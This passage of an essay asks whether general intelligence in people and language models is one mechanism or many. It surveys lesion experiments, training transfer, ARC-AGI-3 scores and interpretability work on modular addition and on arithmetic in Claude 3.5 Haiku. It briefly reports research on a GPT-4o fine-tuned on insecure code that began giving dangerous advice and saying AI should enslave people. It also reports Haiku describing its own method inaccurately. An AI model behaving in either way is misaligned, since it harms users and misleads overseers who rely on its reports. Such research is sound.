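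His result makes it risky to infer a specialized system from a pair of unusual patients. It weakens the case for separating language from reasoning less, because that case also rests on studies of groups of patients and of healthy brains. In Kean's scans, sentences raised activity in the language areas by 1.55 units more than lists of nonwords did. Harder arguments raised it no more than easier ones did, although people took longer over them and made more mistakes.

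The human evidence therefore favours a mind with some specialised systems, including one for language, and at least one system that serves many different tasks. Fodor described the mind in a similar way. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, reach much the same view through evolutionary reasoning. They argue that specialised mechanisms suit problems that recur for many generations, but that changing environments also favoured general mechanisms that could use information from the specialised ones. They give the example of ravens, which can work out how to pull up meat hanging on a long string, a problem their ancestors never faced.

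### Switching off parts of a language model

Engineers can damage a neural network much more precisely than a stroke damages a brain. They usually set the outputs of chosen units to zero and test the network again. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units the way neuroscientists find language areas, by looking for those that respond more to sentences than to nonwords. Disabling a small set of these units made models significantly worse at language tasks.

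Calling the units a language network would be premature. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that the set may have included "outlier" neurons, whose outputs are unusually large. The rest of a model depends on those outputs, so removing them can disrupt nearly everything the model does. The same criticism applies to another group's claim to have found a "core linguistic region", because that group did not check whether the damage harmed language more than other abilities.

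*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. Disabling the 1% of units that responded most to a phenomenon lowered accuracy on judging such sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the dog barks" and "these books", used many of the same units, so the models seem to use a shared mechanism for several grammatical rules. But agreement is a very small part of what a language model does, and the result doesn't show whether the models also use shared units for law and chemistry.

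*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared abilities that are further apart. It looked for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs and units involved in mathematics, in 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images. It disabled these units and, for comparison, random units and units that were barely active during the task. Disabling the "mathematical" units often harmed social reasoning more than disabling the "social" ones, so the results did not form a neat double dissociation. Disabling barely active units also sometimes did more harm than disabling highly active ones. The two abilities may share parts, but it is at least as likely that strong activity is a poor guide to which units a model needs, in which case the experiment never isolated the two abilities.

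Several experiments from 2026 test models as clinicians test people with aphasia. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged the two main kinds of component: attention, which carries information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Damage to each produced a different set of symptoms. Individual symptoms resembled those of human patients, but they combined so differently that the study warns against matching parts of a model with areas of the brain. Like Minsky's agents Find and Get, the two components are divided by type of operation, and both contribute to every subject.

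*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that targeted damage can isolate circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but that the resulting patterns of impairment overlapped heavily. Both findings can be true because a function can depend critically on a few parts and also need many others that it shares with other functions.

Some models are divided into parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word to only a few of these parts, called experts. Damage to one expert may have limited effects simply because most of the text never reaches it. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) raises this problem and therefore includes tests on damaged ordinary models as well.

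### Practice and schooling

Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another. Psychologists call it "far" when the domains have little obvious in common. If all thinking draws on one capacity, exercising that capacity in any domain should produce far transfer.

Practice can produce a very narrow skill. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who spent more than 230 hours learning to remember longer strings of digits. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the researchers gave him letters, he could remember only about six.

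Many psychologists hoped for more from working-memory training. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and people with better working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had volunteers follow a series of squares on a screen and a series of spoken letters, and report whenever a square or letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier in its series. After up to 19 days of training, they did better on reasoning puzzles than people who had not trained.

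Later research has been discouraging. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 publications and found that working-memory training improved performance on other working-memory tasks. It did not reliably improve reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some activity, which controls for motivation and the expectation of improving. In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 participants. After allowing for placebo effects and journals' tendency to favor positive results, they found that working-memory training and other kinds of cognitive training produced essentially no improvement on tasks unlike those practiced.

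These failures are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of exercises can strengthen a general capacity, but they are not good evidence that no such capacity exists. The runner's working memory need not have improved at all, since he had found a way to use what he knew about running. A general capacity may be real but hard to change, as adult height is.

Schooling has much broader effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018). Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the benefit of education. They used three kinds of study that deal with this problem.

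| How the studies separated schooling from ability | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| They compared people who had similar test scores earlier in life | 1.2 IQ points |
| They used a change in the law that made pupils stay longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| They compared children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 5.2 IQ points |

Scores rose in every broad category of ability that the studies covered, and some of the benefit lasted into old age. These gains could reflect an improvement in one general capacity or in many separate skills, because schools teach reading, arithmetic, science and much else at the same time.

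Ritchie and two other colleagues had tried to separate these possibilities in 2015, using data from 1,091 Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. A model in which education improved particular skills directly, without first raising g, fitted the results best. This was only one group of people, and the conclusion depends on a statistical model of g, with all the difficulties Thomson's dice exposed. But it shows why broad improvement after broad teaching is poor evidence for a single capacity. Strong evidence would require narrow teaching to have broad effects, which is rare in people.

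### Teaching a model one subject

Researchers can train a language model on a single subject and then test it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little in other fields.

The models differed in many ways, so Huan's group then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce someone else's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved the model's results in other domains, while supervised fine-tuning often worsened them and changed the model's internal states and choice of words far more.

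The same model, taught the same subject, therefore looked like a general learner under one method and a narrow one under the other. Someone who had tried only one method would have confidently attributed to the model a result that was largely due to how it was taught.

AlphaZero used separate networks for chess and shogi, so training in shogi could not have harmed its chess. If supervised fine-tuning in mathematics makes a model worse at other tasks, those tasks must depend on some of the numbers that the training changed. So the model does not have a completely separate part for each task. But the tasks might share a writing style or a way of following instructions rather than a method of solving problems.

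The gains from reinforcement learning are similarly ambiguous. The model may have improved a process it uses in every subject, such as checking an argument for mistakes. Or it may have learned to write longer answers, which would let it use many separate abilities more fully. The model's original training text probably also covered every subject in the tests, so training in mathematics might only have made the model more likely to use what it already knew.

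Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. On a selected set of questions about other things, the trained model gave seriously objectionable answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave almost none. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

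In a further test, the requests in the training examples said that the flawed code was for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code but did not start giving objectionable answers elsewhere. The change in its general conduct therefore depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone, and not just on the code.

This broad change after narrow training, which is rare in people, is good evidence that something in the model affects its answers on many subjects. But the change is in conduct, not ability. If a company told a hundred specialists to be rude to customers, letters from every department would change, even though the chemists and the lawyers still had no expertise in common.

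To get evidence of a shared problem-solving process, researchers would need to disable or strengthen part of a model and find that its results in chess, law and chemistry rose or fell together while its fluency, manner and factual knowledge stayed the same. They would also need to show that equal changes to other parts did not have this effect. Most experiments on models so far have either measured only how damage affects language or measured the effects of training without locating the part that changed.

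## What new tasks can reveal

An examiner who cannot open a system or damage its parts can still choose which questions to ask it. In principle, no set of questions can rule out a lookup table, because a large enough table would contain every answer. But a system of limited size, built before a task existed, can store the answer only if its makers happened to prepare for that task, and they cannot prepare for every task because a complete table for a large domain would be far too big. Performance on new tasks is therefore good evidence about whether a system computes its answers, though it is usually weaker evidence about whether a single mechanism computes them.

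The simplest method is to compare a system's performance on questions written before and after its training. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, but much worse on later ones. The most likely explanation is that its training text included the older problems.

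However, a new question can have the same answer as one already stored. Perhaps nobody has ever asked for the square root of 81 in the style of a pirate, but a lookup table that ignores the style can still return 9. A test is more revealing if the change to the question makes the stored answer wrong.

### Altered problems and new mixtures

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most language models scored lower on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems, and every model in the study did worse on these. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190 (44 + 58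 + 88), but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The models that answered 185 almost certainly didn't look it up. They calculated it, apparently assuming that every number in a school problem matters. Children make the same assumption. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most worked out an answer from the two numbers, such as 36.

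Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of tasks rather than their details. One task was addition in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 10 follows 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. GPT-4 was almost always right about two-digit sums in base ten and much less often right in base nine. In another task, models judged whether chess openings were legal when knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only under familiar conditions.

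That is a fair reading, but a lower score doesn't show that a system has no general method. Someone who adds in columns uses a procedure that works in any base and a memorised list of single-digit sums that works in only one. In base nine she would have to replace the list (7 + 2 is written 10) and would make more mistakes for a while. Human experts also depend on familiar conditions. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master put back far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

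Newer models do better than GPT-4 and its contemporaries on altered questions, such as those with shuffled answers in Ku's law-school admission test. But small changes can still cause mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues found with sets of closely related prompts.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, remove familiar subject matter by asking for proofs about meaningless symbols. The proofs are written in a small formal language, and a program checks every step. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, had scored 99.5% on a mathematics competition for strong American school students but came in the bottom half of the 24 models on these proofs. It solved 6% of one set of proof-writing tasks, while OpenAI's o3 solved 22%. On another set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 35%, although only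 3.4 points separated them on an ordinary mathematics test. Models with similar marks on the ordinary test evidently differed greatly in their ability to manage without stored knowledge.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a proof with a faulty step and then reject the same step when given it by itself. This is weak evidence that writing proofs and judging inferences rely on separate mechanisms in these models, because people also overlook mistakes in their own drafts that they would notice in isolation. People may do this because they are attending to the argument as a whole.

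An examiner can also test familiar skills in new combinations. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can write a few sentences on a given topic using several randomly chosen skills, such as a metaphor and a red herring. A hundred skills make about 75 million sets of five, and pairing each set with each of a hundred topics gives about 7.5 billion possible tasks, most of which cannot have occurred in any training text. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills.

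This kind of test gives some evidence about whether general intelligence is one capacity or many. A router that sends each request to a single specialist will fail if one sentence requires five specialists. A system that passes can combine the skills, either because one process has them all or because something coordinates separate processes. Still, every skill in *Skill-Mix* is a writing skill, so a specialist in writing could pass.

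### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games in which nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a test of how efficiently a system learns, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover that by trying moves and watching the results.

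The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. They require only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block one another, or that one thing can be inside another. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic kind of move. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers checked that the games were different by comparing the programs that would solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. Suppose each solution takes 1,000 lines. A joint program of 900 lines would show that the games were nearly the same problem, while one of 1,900 lines would show that they had little in common. A system that plays many such games well therefore cannot be relying on one finished solution. If it uses the same process in all of them, that process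 is more likely to be the one that finds the solutions.

A score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure comes from the better performers among ten members of the public who tried the game. A player that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, and one that takes fewer gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish them all.

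When the test came out, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The scoring formula exaggerates how little they could do, because a model that finished every level using five times as many actions as a human would score only 4%. Even so, the models had plainly learned very little, since completing only the first of five levels in as many actions as a human would have earned nearly 7%.

Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, which finished five demonstration games that no model had beaten before. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79%. All these scores are for the standard setup, which gives every model the same simple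 interface.

A lookup table is no longer a serious explanation of such scores, because the grid can be coloured in about 10⁴⁹³² ways and the right move also depends on what has happened earlier. The models' notes show some of what they do instead. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

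In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For the maze, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is a working example of the adaptable design, in which one system makes specialists as it needs them. We do not know whether the system that makes them is a single process. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the symbolic notes but said that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that too little was known about how the system worked.

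### What the adapted setup adds

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, but only with an adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize reports such results separately from those in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

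OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explained that the setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of the history, although the company trains its models to work with both. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's official score as 7.8%. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

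ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, the model scored nearly full marks even at the lowest setting. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The standard setup puts a model in roughly the position of Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting memories, playing the game with a notebook beside him. If he had struggled, that would not have shown that he was unable to reason about the game.

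The adapted setup supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. In March the foundation had tried a very different kind of help, hiring researchers to build general-purpose software around a model, with three public games as examples. With one of these packages, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the package. The success on the first game was probably due partly to the people who had designed the strategy. A memory that improves play across the whole collection of games is closer to what psychologists mean by a general resource.

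The memory also changes what the score measures. The network is the same in both columns of the table, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how the system around it stores its work and returns it. Anyone answering "one mechanism or many?" has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its memory.

### How new is a new task?

Even a secret test may resemble something a system has practised. The earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, in which the player works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other. The scoring puzzles are private, so the models should not have seen them. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. Eighteen months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

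But the models had apparently seen a great many similar puzzles. A model receives these puzzles as grids of digits, and while working on one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those digits, but *ARC-AGI-3* points out that the prompt had not given the colour code or mentioned ARC. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Any private puzzle will then resemble some that the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

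The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games unlike the public ones. But developers have had eight months to build practice games in the same format. The rise from 0.5% to 79% could reflect a better general ability to learn, a lot of practice at learning grid games, or both. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because the leading companies keep their training data secret.

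*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and no internet access. The system did not change the model's weights in response to the test games. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules with short runs of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and reusable code in files that anyone could have read. This is good evidence of learning during play, although one version of the system used weights from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so earlier practice may have improved how it explored.

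The foundation's view has shifted. In March it argued that models reason well only in domains where their training has supplied enough knowledge and a way to check answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. The claim about people is too strong, as the card puzzle about vowels and beer drinkers suggests. If the claim about models were right, a model would be much like a collection that developers extend one domain at a time. By September ARC Prize was calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it denied that a perfect score would prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which many real problems lack.

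### Proofs that nobody had written

Long-open mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty. However large and secret the training data, they cannot contain a proof that nobody has found.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. One can calculate the determinant of a table with 20 rows in a few thousand steps, but the obvious way to calculate its permanent is to add up 20! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate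 permanents in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

No lookup table could have contained these proofs. They may well include many remembered pieces, as human proofs do, but somebody or something had to work out how to combine them, which retrieval alone cannot do.

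A proof of a hard theorem is hardly any evidence that the process that found it also writes poems. A company could have put a theorem prover and a poetry program behind a router and released the same proof, and a harder theorem would not change that. A more useful test would require mathematics and poetry at once. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming, and it succeeded. A router that could only choose between the two programs would have failed. But Euclid's proof is so well known that rhyming versions may already have existed. A proof of a new theorem in verse would be better evidence, though a prover and a poetry program that passed drafts back and forth might manage even that.

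Success in a domain that a model's makers had not prepared it for would also be evidence against a fixed collection of specialists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and made substantial progress in robotics. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. A fixed collection with no specialist for robots should not be able to do this. However, the model may still have had a good deal of related training, and only Anthropic knows how much.

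### Uneven ability

OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the games, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is cut, some set of closed loops passes along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for decades, whereas ordinary people can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

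Mitchell uses the common term "jagged intelligence" for such contrasts. She writes that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that this is not true of AI. Her claim is compatible with the strong correlations between models' test scores. Those correlations show only that a model that outscores others in law tends to outscore them in medicine too, not that a model that can solve an olympiad problem can also solve a child's problem.

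A collection of specialists would naturally explain jaggedness, since a system might have an excellent specialist for graph theory and none for games. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a pattern of abilities "strange" if it combines superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. They expect AI to remain strange even when it is very capable. They also think that neither a good nor a bad result on one test shows much about a system's other abilities, so a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine can do much else.

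They also reply that human ability is just as uneven. People learn to talk without lessons but are poor at abstract logic, and they cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Human ability looks uniform partly because people choose the tasks, and it would look very uneven on tasks chosen to suit dolphins.

This is a good reason not to treat the human pattern as the standard for general intelligence. But it doesn't show that a single process can be uneven, because people probably have some specialised systems, including one for language. A better reason to think a single process can be uneven is that its training can be, since developers give their models far more practice in programming than in counting coffee mugs.

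Where the failures occur is more informative than their unevenness. A fixed collection of specialists should fail mostly on questions outside or between their subjects. A store of worked examples should fail mostly on rare or altered questions in any subject. A single process with a poor memory should do badly on long tasks, whether they involve contracts or mazes. The mistake about the kiwis looks like reliance on familiar examples. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the games was at least partly a memory problem, since keeping its reasoning between moves and summarising old material raised the score a lot.

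The newest models offer fewer such clues. As Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the model still falls well short of people in important parts of many tasks, but the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and are harder to describe. This makes them harder to match to any particular mechanism.

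## What has been found inside neural networks

When a system makes too few mistakes to show how it works, an examiner has to look inside it. A neural network's owner can read every number in it and record every step it takes, but it is hard to work out what the numbers are for. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a group of parts that together carry out an identifiable step, and they have had the most success with very small networks.

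### A network that stopped memorising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its only task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock that has 113 of them. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest as a test.

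The network soon got all the training questions right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, just as a lookup table of the training questions would. Its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

A table of some 3,800 answers cannot supply the other 9,000, so the network must have begun to compute. Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network treats numbers as angles, as an ordinary clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees from the top and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

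cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 10 and 5, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which belong to an angle of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network then gives a score to each possible answer, at angle C:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12 from 15, because a full turn leaves cosines and sines unchanged.

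With 113 hours on the clock, neighbouring answers would have almost equal scores. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the one before. An answer that is too large by 8 is then 112/113 of a turn away, almost a full circle, so it scores 0.998. But it scores much lower on some of the other circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

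To check their account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. When they removed any one of the five circles, the network's error grew much larger. When they kept only the five circles, the error fell by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise.

Because they knew the finished method, they could also measure the change before it appeared in the test scores. At each stage of training, they removed the five circles from the network and measured its error on the training questions. This would barely affect a network that relied on memory, but would greatly increase the error of one that relied on the circles. They also tested the network with only the circles kept, to see how well the calculation worked alone.

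| Passes through the training questions | Training questions | Other questions | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Become correct | Mostly wrong | It memorises answers and does not use the circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stay correct | Mostly wrong | It comes to rely more and more on the circles |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stay correct | Become correct | The memorised answers fade away |

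The calculation was therefore developing for thousands of passes before the test scores improved. In the middle period, the network answered training questions partly by retrieval and partly by computation, but its perfect scores on those questions did not reveal the shift from one to the other.

The change depended on "weight decay", a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters. The circles need smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours the circles. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network kept memorising. This fits the finding that larger networks start using reusable patterns once their memory is full.

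### Two methods, one set of answers

Other networks learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda's group had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others also arranged the numbers in circles, but then used the midpoint between the two numbers being added. This method is called the Pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza.

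On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 is near the rim, at the upper right, and the midpoint of 10 and 5 is near the centre, at the lower left. Both points are on the same straight line through the centre, as is the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 3 o'clock. A network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only averages and absolute values, whereas the Clock method requires multiplication.

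On a single circle, the Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7. The midpoint of two numbers at angles A and B is |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre of a circle with radius 1, so the midpoint of opposite numbers is at the centre, which is on every line. The pair 1 and 7 therefore has the same midpoint as the pair 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues limited one such network to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4%, and with all its circles 100%. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

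These networks are real examples of behavioural twins. They give the same answers to all 3,481 questions, so you couldn't tell them apart by examining their answers. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart partly because a network also produces a numerical score for each possible answer. Pizza networks, unlike Clock networks, give the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The scores are therefore evidence of the process that produced them, as the isotopes in sugar are.

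The method a network learned depended on its design. The Clock was more common when the network could make full use of attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the other methods.

It is also debatable whether the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each cluster of neurons raises the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one whose score every cluster raises.

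Both descriptions can be correct. One person may add on an abacus and another on paper, and both may carry tens while moving their hands differently. Whether they count as using the same method depends on how detailed the description is.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A commercial language model is far too large for this kind of complete analysis, and its neurons are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore train a more readable set of components, called "features", to imitate part of the model, a method Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers trace how these features affect one another as the model answers a question. The imitation is only approximate,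 so the researchers then test their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and includes a feature that acts like a table entry saying that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer.

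When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found the same two paths inside the model as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it computed the answer, even when the answer is right and the account is sensible.

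The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a list of academic references, at volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

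This is good evidence that the model uses one step for several subjects, because the researchers changed that step and the answer changed as they expected. In the references, however, the shared step supplies only the last digit of a date. The model must first detect that a sum is needed and select the numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this across such different texts.

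The same model also retrieves facts and combines them. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas, which help it to answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model must have stored the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, since nobody could work that out by reasoning, but it reached that fact by first identifying the state. They also found a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin, so this one answer came partly from a two-step inference and partly from something closer to a memorised association.

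### Many narrow rules

Arithmetic in other language models appears to rely on a larger number of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. In that model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to account for most of its success at simple arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. Their combined effect gives 158 the highest score, although no single neuron identifies it.

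Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model's rules are less strict. Each one slightly raises the scores of some answers, and together they usually raise the right answer's score the most.

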